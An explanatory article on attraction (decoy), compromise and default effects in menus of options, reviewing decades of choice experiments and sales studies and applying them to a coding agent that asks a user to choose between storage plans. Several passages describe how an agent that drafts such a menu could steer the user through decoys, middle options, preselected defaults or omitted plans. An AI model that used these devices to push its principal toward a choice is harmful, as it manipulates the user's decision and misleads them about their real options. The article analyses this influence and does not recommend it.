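# Decoy, compromise and default effects in menus of options, including menus written by AI systems

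## What a menu of options is and three ways its make-up can shift a choice

What a person picks from a menu can depend on the other options and on which option is preselected. An option may be chosen more often because the menu also contains something plainly worse than it (the attraction effect), because it is in the middle (the compromise effect), or because it applies if the person does nothing (the default effect). *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced the attraction effect to research on consumer choice, and *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) proposed the compromise effect.

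The definitions all use one example. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's instructions, is setting up storage for a web application. Two plans would work, and the agent asks the user to choose one. Fast handles 9,000 reads a second and costs $80 a month. Cheap handles 4,000 reads a second and costs $30 a month. Neither plan is better on both speed and price, so the choice depends on whether another 5,000 reads a second are worth $50 a month to this user.

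The two plans and any preselected answer make up the menu. The user is the principal, the person or body the AI system acts for and asks for an answer. The agent is the menu-setter because it decides which options appear and which, if any, to preselect.

### A decoy, a more extreme plan and a default

Now suppose the agent lists a third plan. Two candidates show how much depends on where the newcomer sits.

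| Plan | Reads per second | Price per month | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9,000 | $80 | target |
| Cheap | 4,000 | $30 | competitor |
| Legacy | 8,000 | $90 | decoy for Fast |
| Premium | 14,000 | $130 | more extreme plan, which puts Fast in the middle |

Legacy is slower and more expensive than Fast, so a user who cares about speed and price has no reason to choose it. Compared with Cheap, Legacy costs three times as much but runs twice as fast. This makes Legacy a decoy, an added option that is worse than the target in every respect but not worse than the competitor in every respect. The target (here, Fast) is the option the decoy is meant to help, and the competitor (here, Cheap) is the target's main rival. These roles can swap. For example, a plan with 3,000 reads at $40 would be a decoy for Cheap.

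Researchers usually allow a tie on one attribute. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and the two are not identical. By that definition, a decoy for Fast can cost $80 or more and handle more than 4,000 but no more than 9,000 reads a second. Huber and colleagues distinguished decoys by their position within those limits. A plan with 9,000 reads at $100 extends the range of prices, the attribute on which Fast is weak. A plan with 7,000 reads at $80 adds a new level of speed, the attribute on which Fast is strong. Legacy does both, but the user has to compare two numbers to notice that Fast dominates it.

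An attraction effect occurs when adding a decoy to the menu increases the target's share of choices. A decoy can instead increase the competitor's share, which is usually called a repulsion effect (Evans, Holmes and colleagues, *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*).

Premium is a different kind of addition, one that a user with heavy traffic might well want. But adding it moves Fast from the expensive end of a two-plan menu to the middle, between Cheap and Premium on both attributes. A compromise effect is a rise in an option's share when a change to the menu makes that option the middle one. The agent could instead put Cheap in the middle by listing a basic plan with 1,000 reads at $10.

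Some added options fall between the two cases. A plan with 9,500 reads at $130 is slightly faster than Fast, so Fast does not dominate it, but few users would pay $50 for 500 extra reads. Adding it makes Fast look like the better deal and also puts Fast in the middle. Simonson pointed out that such an addition gives a chooser two separate reasons to favour the same option, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which effect shifted the choice.

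A default leaves the list of plans alone. The agent offers Fast and Cheap as before, but marks Fast, so that pressing the enter key accepts it. The default is the option that takes effect, or already carries the mark, if the chooser does nothing. A question with no default, which the chooser has to answer, is an active choice. The default effect is the difference in an option's share between being the default and not being it. Here is what it might look like across 100 users (all the shares in this section are illustrative figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy):

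| Same two plans | Fast | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast is the default | 55 | 45 |
| Cheap is the default | 35 | 65 |
| Active choice | 40 | 60 |

The default effect on Fast is 20 percentage points compared with making Cheap the default, and 15 compared with an active choice. The size of any published effect therefore depends on its baseline. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, define the effect as the difference between an opt-out question, where people are included unless they decline, and an opt-in question, where they are included only if they agree. They exclude studies that compare a default only with a forced choice.

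*(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) has a notation that separates default effects from attraction and compromise effects. It describes a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of alternatives and f, the frame, is any other observable feature that affects the choice but has no bearing on a rational assessment of the alternatives. Adding Legacy or Premium changes A, while setting a default changes only f. A default effect therefore conflicts with the assumption that the same set of options yields the same choice, whereas attraction and compromise effects conflict with assumptions about how choices respond when options are added.

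### Regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives

Standard models of choice include two rules about adding options to a menu. Under the weaker rule, called regularity, a new option cannot raise the share of choices that go to an option already on the menu. Formally, if A is a subset of B and x is in A, then the probability of choosing x from A is at least as high as the probability of choosing x from B.

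| Menu | Fast | Cheap | Newcomer | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Cheap | 40 | 60 | – | starting point |
| Fast, Cheap, Premium | 32 | 48 | 20 | holds: both old shares fell |
| Fast, Cheap, Legacy | 46 | 52 | 2 | broken: Fast rose from 40 to 46 |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is stricter. It requires that adding an option leave the ratio between the shares of any two existing options unchanged, so the new option must reduce each existing option's share in proportion to that share.

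| Menu | Fast | Cheap | Newcomer | Fast : Cheap | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Cheap | 40 | 60 | – | 2 : 3 | starting point |
| Fast, Cheap, Premium (one outcome) | 32 | 48 | 20 | 2 : 3 | holds |
| Fast, Cheap, Premium (another outcome) | 36 | 34 | 30 | 18 : 17 | broken |

Davis-Stober and colleagues prefer the name "constant ratio rule" because economists have used the longer name for several different conditions. Here, the longer name always means the rule about ratios.

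Any menu that breaks regularity also breaks independence. If Fast gains share when a third plan is added, Cheap must lose some, because the shares cannot add up to more than 100, so the ratio between them changes. But a menu can break independence without breaking regularity. In the last row of the table, both old plans lost share, as regularity requires, and the ratio still changed.

The two rules also differ in what a violation implies about the people choosing. Suppose each of 100 users has a fixed ranking of the plans and picks the highest-ranked plan on offer. When Legacy is added, a user who had picked Cheap can stay with Cheap or move to Legacy, but won't move to Fast, because that user ranks Cheap above Fast. So Fast cannot gain users, and a rise from 40 to 46 means that at least some users did not have fixed rankings or did not follow them. This is why Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice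 in Context*, treat a failure of regularity as a violation of value maximization, the assumption that each option has a value to the consumer, who chooses the one with the highest value.

Unlike a violation of regularity, a violation of independence does not prove that the menu changed people's preferences. Premium resembles Fast more than it resembles Cheap, so we would expect it to draw mostly on people who like speed, leaving perhaps 20 for Fast, 55 for Cheap and 25 for Premium. That breaks the ratio rule, though every one of those users may be consistent. Even the 36, 34 and 30 in the table could come from fixed rankings, but 26 of the 60 users who preferred Cheap to Fast would need the odd ranking of Premium first, Cheap second and Fast last. Some people presumably do want either the best or the least expensive option and dislike the middle one, but 26 in 100 would be a lot. A compromise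 effect of this kind therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the menu changed people's preferences.

### Relative and absolute share

A sentence like "Premium helped Fast" can mean two things. Absolute share is the fraction of all choosers who take an option. Relative share counts only those who took one of the two original options:

relative share of Fast = Fast ÷ (Fast + Cheap)

With Legacy on the menu, the absolute share of Fast rose from 40% to 46% and its relative share rose from 40% to about 47% (46 out of 98). The two measures nearly agree because hardly anyone picks a decoy. With Premium, in the outcome that broke independence, the absolute share of Fast fell from 40% to 36%, but its relative share rose from 40% to about 51% (36 out of 70). A firm that sells Fast lost customers, even though Fast went from trailing Cheap to slightly leading it among people who chose one of the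 two.

Simonson expected this ambiguity. Becoming the middle option should help Fast, but Premium is also a close substitute and should take customers from it, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. The firm prediction is that Fast's relative share will rise. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a rise in relative share a weak effect and a rise in absolute share a strong one. Only the strong effect violates regularity when a two-option menu is compared with the same menu plus one option.

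Many experiments compare two three-option menus and never show the two-option menu. One group sees Fast, Cheap and a decoy for Fast, while another sees Fast, Cheap and a decoy for Cheap. Suppose Fast, Cheap and the decoy get 50%, 48% and 2% of choices respectively in the first menu, and 48%, 50% and 2% in the second. Each plan does better alongside its own decoy, which such experiments usually count as an attraction effect. Regularity may still hold. If the two plans alone would have split 50–50, these results could occur because two users in each hundred like the given decoy best and would otherwise have chosen the competitor. A large gap between the menus is harder to explain this way, but the design by itself cannot show that adding an option increased another option's share.

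Shares also describe groups, whereas an agent usually deals with one principal who answers once. If an absolute-share effect holds for every member of a group, it must hold for the group. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that this is not true of relative-share effects. Every member can show one when the group does not, and the group can show one that its members do not. A compromise effect in pooled data is therefore weak evidence about how any particular user will respond to Premium.

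### Leaving an option out, and rewording the question

Suppose the provider also sells a plan called Balanced, with 7,000 reads a second for $45, and the agent does not mention it. Many users would have liked Balanced best, but they will now take Fast or Cheap. This shift does not depend on any psychological quirk. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines a rational chooser as one who picks the best alternative from the set available, so removing that alternative leaves even a rational chooser with something worse. Political scientists have long studied the power to leave options out. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a group with a monopoly over the proposal that goes to the voters. The group can give voters a "take it or leave it" choice, and because nobody offers a rival proposal,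 voters cannot hold out for the one they would prefer.

Adding Legacy or Premium, or marking a default, leaves the user's favourite among the original plans available, and a user with settled preferences can ignore the addition or change the default. Omitting an option is a stronger influence in this sense, because it affects every user, including those with settled preferences. An omission can also change the position of the remaining options. For example, an agent that drops Premium from a three-plan menu removes an option that some users wanted and also moves Fast from the middle to the end.

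The agent could also change the wording while keeping the plans, the prices and the default the same. It could write that Fast "costs $50 more a month" or that Cheap "saves $50 a month". In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) discuss how different descriptions of one decision problem can produce different preferences. This violates the principle of invariance, which holds that a rational choice should not depend on the description. Many authors call this framing, which causes some confusion because Salant and Rubinstein use "frame" more broadly, to include defaults and the order of a list. An experiment that both adds a decoy and rewords the question cannot separate the two effects.

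### When an AI system sets the menu

Shops, employers and governments have long set menus of options. An AI agent often writes a new menu for one person, in the middle of a task, after reading material that the person has not read. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, gives choosing a database for a new project as a typical reason for Claude to stop and ask the user. Claude writes the question and the multiple-choice answers, and the developer's application displays them. In planning mode, Claude explores the user's code before it asks.

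The agent may know how many reads per second the application needs, which plans the provider sells and which would fit. The user, who may know none of this, sees two or three lines of text. Lupia (1992) modelled a similar gap in referendums, where a completely informed agenda-setter proposes one alternative to the status quo and incompletely informed voters accept or reject it. Unlike those voters, the user can ask the agent what other options there are.

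The gap in knowledge between agent and user can help or harm the user. If an agent marks Fast as the default because it has measured the application's traffic, the mark gives the user useful information, and a user who accepts it may be choosing well. Such a default is not a frame in the strict sense, because it bears on a rational assessment of the plans. But the user would see the same mark if the agent had picked Fast out of habit or because its training favoured one provider. A decoy can also work without the agent intending any influence. If the agent lists every plan on the provider's price page to be thorough, and Legacy is among them, the user sees the same menu that a salesman for Fast might have designed.

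Anthropic acknowledges that the listed answers will not always cover what the user wants, and suggests that developers add a free-text choice labelled "Other". A user who already knows about an omitted plan, such as Balanced, can then type its name, but someone who has never heard of it is unlikely to do so.

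## Choice experiments that add a dominated or a more extreme option

Most of the evidence on decoys and middle options comes from questionnaires in which some people choose between two products, others choose from the same two plus a third, and the researcher compares each product's share of the choices. The first experiments of this kind found both the attraction (decoy) effect and the compromise effect. The attraction effect has since become more contested, because several large sets of experiments failed to reproduce it.

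### The 1982 decoy experiment

Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. For beer, for example, the target was a $1.80 six-pack with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the competitor was a $2.60 six-pack rated 70. Different groups saw decoys in different positions, and for some groups the target and the competitor swapped roles.

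| Position of the decoy | Example: decoy for the $1.80 beer | Target's average gain, all six products |
|---|---|---|
| Same price, lower quality | $1.80, quality 40 | 13 points |
| Same price, much lower quality | $1.80, quality 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price, same quality | $2.20, quality 50 | 4 points |
| Higher price, lower quality | $2.20, quality 40 | 8 points |

The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons with the two-option menu, and the average change was 9.2 percentage points. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. These rises violate regularity, and Huber and colleagues knew of no earlier test that had found a violation.

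A decoy beer rated 30 helped the target no more than one rated 40, so making the decoy much worse did not increase its effect. A decoy with the same quality as the target but a higher price produced a 4-point gain, which was not statistically significant. The Legacy storage plan, which is slower and more expensive than Fast, belongs in the last row of the table.

The effects varied widely around these averages. Decoys moved choices of television sets by 16 points and choices of lotteries by 2. One of the two films fell from 24% of choices to 20% with one decoy and 19% with another, while the other film rose from 76% to 84% and 92% with its two decoys.

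Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the choices again with the decoys removed. The effect was much smaller this time, with the target taking 56% of choices with a decoy and 53% without one. Huber and colleagues think many students simply repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some of the effect. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 of 552 cases. In 69 of these they had picked the target when the decoy was there, as the attraction effect predicts, but in the other 40 they had picked the competitor. With so many switches in the opposite direction, a single person's switch is weak evidence that a decoy caused it.

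Later experiments found larger shifts. In Simonson's main experiment, with 372 students, the cheaper of two beers got 31% of choices when only those two were offered, 43% when the menu added a decoy for it, and 19% when the menu added a decoy for its rival. Simonson told some students that their choices would stay confidential and others that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask them to justify them. The difference in a product's share between menus with its own decoy and menus with its rival's was, on average, 17 percentage points larger among students told they might have to justify their choices. It is easy to defend a product by saying that it beats another on the list, whatever the listener's tastes.

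Simonson and Tversky used real products instead of tables of numbers. They offered students $6 or a Cross pen and told them that some would receive what they chose. Given these two options, 36% chose the pen. When the experimenters added an unattractive pen, 2% chose it and 46% chose the Cross pen, but the increase fell short of the usual threshold for significance. In another experiment, students inspected samples of paper towels and facial tissues. When the menu also included a poor towel, 63% chose the good towel, compared with 52% when it included a poor tissue instead.

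### The dispute of 2014

By 2014 researchers had published dozens of studies reporting an attraction effect, nearly all of which used numbers to describe every attribute. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) knew of only five that used anything more realistic, including two by Simonson and Tversky. They could not reproduce any of the five. They ran 38 studies, with participants ranging from university students to picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration.

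| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers for every attribute, plus a picture or a description in words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute that people could see, taste, touch or otherwise judge without a number | 27 | 0 |

The most informative of these studies kept the options the same and changed only the display. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When the probabilities were shown as numbers, adding the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the riskier gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another pair of gambles, tested with 791 people, showed the same pattern.

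The contrast was sharper for televisions. When 240 students saw picture quality as a rating, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When they saw it as a photograph, the target's share fell from 53% to 35%, though this fall was not quite significant. The display itself clearly affected preferences, since the target's share without a decoy was 20 points higher with photographs than with ratings.

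The other realistic tests used options such as jelly beans, popcorn, film sequels and hotel rooms. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength. Adding the diluted drink lowered the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%. The only significant repulsion effect in the 27 tests was for Volvic water, whose share fell from 70% to 52% when a bottle of "Duck Fart Spring Water" was added to the menu.

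Frederick and colleagues suggest that repulsion may be more common than attraction outside tables of numbers, but their results support this less than they first appear to. The target's share fell in 14 of the 19 comparisons with realistic products, and the simple average across all 19 was a fall of about 6 percentage points. The decoys took about 6% of choices on average, so the competitor's share hardly changed. On average, these decoys worked like ordinary poor substitutes that took a few customers from the product they resembled.

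Many of these tests were also small. With 250 people split between two menus, a true rise of 9 points, the average found in 1982, would usually fail to reach significance. Small samples could therefore explain any single null result, but not why 19 comparisons together show no rise.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, independently reached a similar conclusion. In 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 73 menus from 23 product classes, they found 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, describe one of the menus, in which people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite,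 with a drink called "Cola" or "Refreshe" as the decoy.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year with a list of conditions that the failed tests had not met. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), their reply said that the effect can weaken or vanish when people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, have trouble seeing that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson similarly argued that attributes and personal values usually matter more than the make-up of the menu, so it is unsurprising if a decoy has no effect when they strongly favour one option. Simonson maintains that the effect often occurs in well-designed studies and in reality, for instance where price is one of the attributes.

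This reply does seem to apply to some of the failed tests. The decoy for Tropicana orange juice was a supermarket's own juice that cost 20 cents less, and 13% of people chose it, so for them it was presumably not a worse product. The Volvic test began with a 70–30 split. Other tests are harder to dismiss. Almost nobody picked the mouldy orange or the bruised apple, so people evidently saw that these were worse, yet the target's share moved by at most one percentage point.

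A defender of the decoy effect can say that most people know whether they prefer apples or oranges. Even a group that splits 50–50 may consist of people with firm and opposite tastes, whom a decoy would not sway. This is a fair point about fruit, but it makes the effect smaller than its reputation suggests. According to Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), the whole literature has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the options, which they call a clear limitation. This defense also makes the claim hard to test, unless experimenters measure preferences first and then check whether the effect appears among people who are close to indifferent.

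In their reply, Huber, Payne and Puto mention unfamiliarity with the options as one source of weak preferences, which suggests that people who don't know the options well are the most exposed. Someone who has never compared storage plans and is reading a coding agent's summary of three of them is less familiar with the options than someone choosing a piece of fruit.

### Repulsion, films and decoys that may not have been dominated

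Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) tested decoys by asking participants to choose among films by title, in an experiment that met all the conditions Huber, Payne and Puto had set. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* reports that the effect was precisely zero. This is the most damaging single result for the view that decoys work wherever the conditions are right. However, films are only one kind of product, and a title brings up memories and associations that can't be listed as values on two attributes.

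Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) reported that decoys could reliably backfire. Participants looked at three rectangles arranged in a triangle on the screen and picked the one with the largest area. A decoy that resembled one rectangle but was slightly smaller made people choose that rectangle less often.

Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, tested whether this happens only when people judge sizes. Each of their 55 participants completed two sessions of 700 trials. Every option was a pair of partly filled bars. In one session, the bars stood for two equally likely prizes of up to €2, and participants chose a gamble. In the other, their task was to pick the option with the most filling. The researchers recorded eye movements and measured the target's relative share.

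Repulsion appeared in both sessions. The effect was weaker the more a participant compared options one attribute at a time, for example by looking from one horizontal bar to another. People who take in each option as a whole may not notice that one is better than another on every attribute.

A decoy could also make the similar but better option less appealing by association. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) gives the example of one white shirt and two blue ones, where the worse blue shirt is the decoy. A shopper may see the blue shirts as members of one category and judge the better one less favourably because of the worse one's bad features. The same paper distinguishes visual attributes that vary in amount from those that vary in kind, and predicts an attraction effect for amounts and a weaker, absent or reversed effect for kinds. That would explain the results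 with jelly beans and Kool-Aid, where the options differed in flavour. It does not explain the result with Frederick and colleagues' probability wheels, where the decoy had no effect even though a shaded area is an amount.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers another explanation for the conflicting results with shapes, which is that some of the decoys were worse than the competitor as well as the target. Suppose the target is a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, the target dominates the decoy, but the competitor does not because the competitor is narrower. The task, however, is to find the largest area, and the decoy's area is 40 while the other two have areas of 50. Anyone who judges by area will find the decoy worse than both, so it does not favour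 the target.

Four experiments with university students tested this idea. The researchers first showed people pairs of shapes and measured how accurately they could tell that the decoy was worse than the target, and how accurately they could tell that it was worse than the competitor. Accuracy was higher for the comparison with the target, by 8.5 percentage points with rectangles and by 18 points with a new star-like shape, which people judged by how much sand it would take to fill it out to a square.

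They then arranged three shapes in a triangle. With stars, the target's relative share was 53.7% across 42 participants, a small but clear attraction effect. With rectangles it was 50.0% across 68 participants, so the repulsion that Spektor and colleagues reported did not reappear. A reanalysis of the 2022 experiment with bars also found no reliable effect in either direction. In the last experiment, people found it easier to compare the target with the decoy than the competitor with the decoy, especially when the two shapes being compared were side by side. Shapes in a row may therefore produce attraction even when the same shapes in a triangle do not.

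These results cast doubt on repulsion as a general phenomenon, at least with shapes. They don't bear on the findings with films, because none of the four experiments used products. Their support for the attraction effect is weaker, because the rectangles produced no effect even though they had a weaker form of the asymmetry that is supposed to cause it. The shift of 3.7 points in relative share is also much smaller than the shifts of the 1980s, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

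The same idea applies to ordinary menus. Legacy is a decoy for Fast by the usual definition, but it gives users little reason to favour Fast if most of them also prefer Cheap to Legacy and find that comparison as easy as the one between Fast and Legacy.

Hasan and colleagues tried to determine which features of the display affect the attraction effect. Their study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. Participants chose among apartments, and the experiment varied the order of the options, whether participants saw numbers or graphs, and whether the layout made it easy to compare one attribute across apartments. The attraction effect was robust across conditions. Its strength depended on the order and on whether participants saw numbers or graphs, but not on the layout, which some earlier experiments had found to be decisive.

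The attraction effect can therefore occur without numbers. Aviz (2016), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, also found good evidence of it in two experiments with scatterplots, though a third, with real datasets, was inconclusive. Presenting options in numbers also doesn't guarantee the effect. Hasan and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and Trueblood (2023) in which people chose between tasks whose difficulty and length were given in numbers, and the result was a weak repulsion effect.

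The attraction effect seems most reliable when people can compare the options directly and quickly see that one is worse than another, as in a list of storage plans with speeds and prices. When an agent asks whether to rewrite a module or patch it, the choice is more like one between films, and the experiments give little reason to expect a decoy to work there.

### Middle options

Simonson tested the compromise effect on apartments, calculators, calculator batteries, mouthwash and television sets. On average, an option's share was 17.5 points higher when it was the middle one, and the difference was significant in nine of 11 cases.

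That average needs careful interpretation, because for most of the products it does not compare a two-option menu with a three-option one. For example, all the students could choose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. For some of them, the questionnaire also described a third battery but marked it as unavailable.

| Batteries on the menu | 12 hours, 2% risk | 14 hours, 4% risk |
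|---|---|---|
| These two only | 57% | 43% |
| Plus an unavailable battery: 10 hours, no risk | 66% | 34% |
| Plus an unavailable battery: 16 hours, 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

Simonson compared the last two rows, which differ by 26 points for each battery. Compared with the two-option menu, one battery gained 9 points from being in the middle and the other gained 17. The result is still striking because nobody could buy the third battery, so the real choice was the same for everyone.

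Simonson also expected people to choose the middle option more often when they had to justify their choices. They did in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main experiment the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not significant. Having to justify their choices did clearly strengthen the attraction effect.

The best-known test of the compromise effect used Minolta cameras. Simonson and Tversky took the pictures, descriptions and prices from a shop catalogue. One group of 106 people chose between two cameras, and another group of 115 chose among three.

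| Camera | Price | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | – | 21% |

The relative share of the 3000i rose from 50% to 72%, far more than chance would produce. Its absolute share rose by 7 points. A real increase in absolute share would violate regularity, but with groups of this size a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

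The result is still hard to explain with fixed preferences. Even if the true share of the 3000i only stayed at 50%, fixed preferences would imply that nearly everyone who bought the 7000i would otherwise have bought the cheapest camera. Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern when they first showed people five cameras, including these three, so people were not simply learning from the menu what the market offered.

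A middle option can draw many more buyers from the cheapest option than from the most expensive one. Simonson and Tversky repeatedly found that people avoided the lowest quality on a menu but did not mind the highest price. One of their examples used an Emerson cassette player at $39.99, a Sony at $64.99 and a better Sony at $149.99. When only the Emerson and the better Sony were offered, 51% of people chose the Emerson and 49% chose the better Sony. When all three were offered, 9% chose the Emerson, 48% the cheaper Sony and 43% the better Sony.

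They call this pattern polarization. In further tests with dental insurance, binoculars and computers, adding a middle option raised the absolute share of the highest-quality option in five of seven cases. These increases violate regularity without a decoy.

For storage plans, this suggests that adding an option can more easily steer buyers toward speed than toward a low price. Adding Premium should help Fast against Cheap, since Cheap is then the slowest of three plans. Adding a basic plan below Cheap may do little to help Cheap against Fast. The compromise effect is more symmetric when neither attribute is a price. In Simonson's experiment with calculators, where more functions meant less reliability, a model gained from becoming the middle option, whichever end of the range was extended.

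### Relative and absolute share in the pooled results

Heath and Chatterjee (1995), in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, combined the early decoy experiments and found a similar tilt towards quality. Decoys reduced the share of lower-quality competitors more than that of higher-quality ones. The ratio of the two main options' shares shifted throughout, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the target's absolute share rose enough to violate regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

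In the widest comparison, *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. In the similarity effect, a new option takes the most share from the option it resembles. All three effects robustly changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly.

Adding a decoy or an extreme option may bring the target option few extra customers, even when the target's share clearly rises relative to its rival's. Castillo points out that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two separate effects, only one of which violates regularity.

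The pooled evidence on middle options is mixed. An analysis of 83 comparisons between menus found that, after adjusting for differences in research design, adding an option raised both the relative and the absolute share of the product it put in the middle. That adjustment may explain part of the disagreement, because the result depends heavily on the baseline and the attributes. Results also depend on the statistical method. When researchers reanalysed five published studies, with 738 participants in total, using measures less prone to bias, at least a quarter of the results changed qualitatively.

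Cai and Pleskac warn that the effects depend on how the options are arranged on their attributes, and that nearly all the studies have used one arrangement. Leading models of choice make very different predictions about other arrangements, so nobody can yet say how large either effect would be on a menu that an agent happened to draw up from a provider's price list.

### What hypothetical choices leave out

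In most of these experiments nobody paid for anything, so people may have answered carelessly, which can determine whether an effect appears. Frederick and colleagues repeated their television study with 4,033 people who had to answer a question before they could continue reading a web page. When quality was shown as a number, 16% chose the decoy, and adding it changed the target's share from 29% to 28%. They then assumed that everyone who chose the decoy had answered at random, and that each of the other televisions had received the same number of random answers. After they subtracted those answers, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 10% to 23%, a significant attraction effect. This result depends on their assumption, which is reasonable.

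The attraction effect also occurs in the laboratory when the stakes are real. Simonson and Tversky describe an unpublished study by Payne, Bettman and Simonson in which people played one of their chosen bets for money. Bets were 17% more popular, on average, when they dominated another bet on the menu. But the experimenters still picked the bets so that the main options would be close in appeal, and showed them side by side with nothing else to consider.

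The questionnaires also supplied information that shoppers rarely have. Simonson told students to assume that the products were alike in every respect not listed. Outside the laboratory, a person can ask a friend, read a review or recall a bad experience with a brand, and any of these could outweigh the effect of adding a third option. But someone in a hurry may consider less information than a paid participant does.

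Perhaps the largest gap in these experiments is that people usually had to choose something. In the beer question, for example, students had to suppose that they must buy one of the brands. A shopper can leave without buying, and a user can tell an agent not to buy any paid storage. If a decoy made the whole menu look worse, some people would buy nothing, but an experiment that forces a choice would miss this. Sales records can show it if someone also counted how many people saw the menu.

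## Sales records and field tests from shops and restaurants

There is less evidence from real purchases than from questionnaires, and it is mixed. Records from a diamond website suggest that decoys add considerably to profits, but records from wine shoppers suggest a shift of only about 1%. An experiment on a flight-search site found no general effect. The main evidence on middle options is seven years of bills from one German restaurant, where dishes usually sold slightly better once they were no longer the cheapest or most expensive in their category.

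### Diamonds that are better and cheaper than other diamonds

*Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (Wu and Cosguner, 2020) studied sales at a leading online jeweller. Frederick and colleagues had objected that shoppers rarely see every attribute of a product as a number. Diamonds are nearly an exception, because cut, weight, colour and clarity largely determine a stone's quality.

Decoys can arise on these sites without anyone planning them. While shopping for an engagement ring, Wu noticed that prices changed constantly and that a better stone sometimes cost less than a worse one. UBC Sauder's *Retailers use ‘decoy effect’ to lure consumers into buying pricier products* (2021) gives the example of a half-carat stone at $3,000, a one-carat stone at $10,000 and a 1.05-carat stone at $9,500. The one-carat stone is a decoy for the 1.05-carat stone, which is larger and cheaper, and the half-carat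 stone is the competitor.

The data covered more than 100,000 stones listed each day for eight months, according to a summary by Claude Opus 4.6 on Cosguner's website. Wu and Cosguner modelled each stone's hazard, which is roughly its chance of selling on a given day if it has not sold yet. Sales records do not show what shoppers noticed, so the model jointly estimates how likely shoppers are to notice that one stone dominates another and how much faster the dominating stone sells once they do.

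Shoppers detected dominance only 11% to 25% of the time, depending on the price range, but when they did, the dominating stone's hazard rose by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. They noticed dominance most often among stones priced from $2,000 to $5,000. Among stones priced from $10,000 to $20,000, they noticed it least often but responded most strongly. In that range, a multiplier of 3.2 that applies 11% of the time raises a stone's average chance of selling by about 24%.

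The same 24% would result if shoppers detected dominance 24% of the time and detection doubled the chance of a sale. The sales data do not record which stones a shopper compared, so telling these two cases apart depends on the model's assumptions. The low detection rates are therefore less certain than the finding that dominating stones sell faster.

Wu and Cosguner estimate that the decoy effect raises the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%, or about $9 million a year according to the summary. The increase is 25.4% for the cheapest range and 13.9% for the most expensive, and extra sales of dominating stones outweigh lost sales of decoys. The estimates come from comparing the actual market, where listings were not randomised, with a modelled market without the decoy effect.

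Other causes could explain part of the result. A dominating stone is a good deal compared with at least one other stone, so researchers have to model the appeal of its low price separately from the effect of a visibly worse stone nearby. Shoppers who sort a list by price will also see the cheaper stone first. Someone about to buy the one-carat stone who finds the 1.05-carat stone for $500 less will sensibly switch, and that sale can be explained without an attraction effect. An attraction effect would require the larger stone to win over people who would otherwise have bought the half-carat stone. Sales records do not show what a buyer would have chosen from a different list.

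### Experiments that added decoys to real menus

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by adding the decoy. Doyle and colleagues did this with baked beans in a local grocery store in 1999. They added either a brand that matched the better beans in quality but cost more, or low-quality beans in damaged cans, and the sales showed an attraction effect.

*No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test on a working flight-search site. The site recommended two itineraries at the top of its results, the cheapest and the fastest. In some searches it also recommended a third, a decoy for one of these two.

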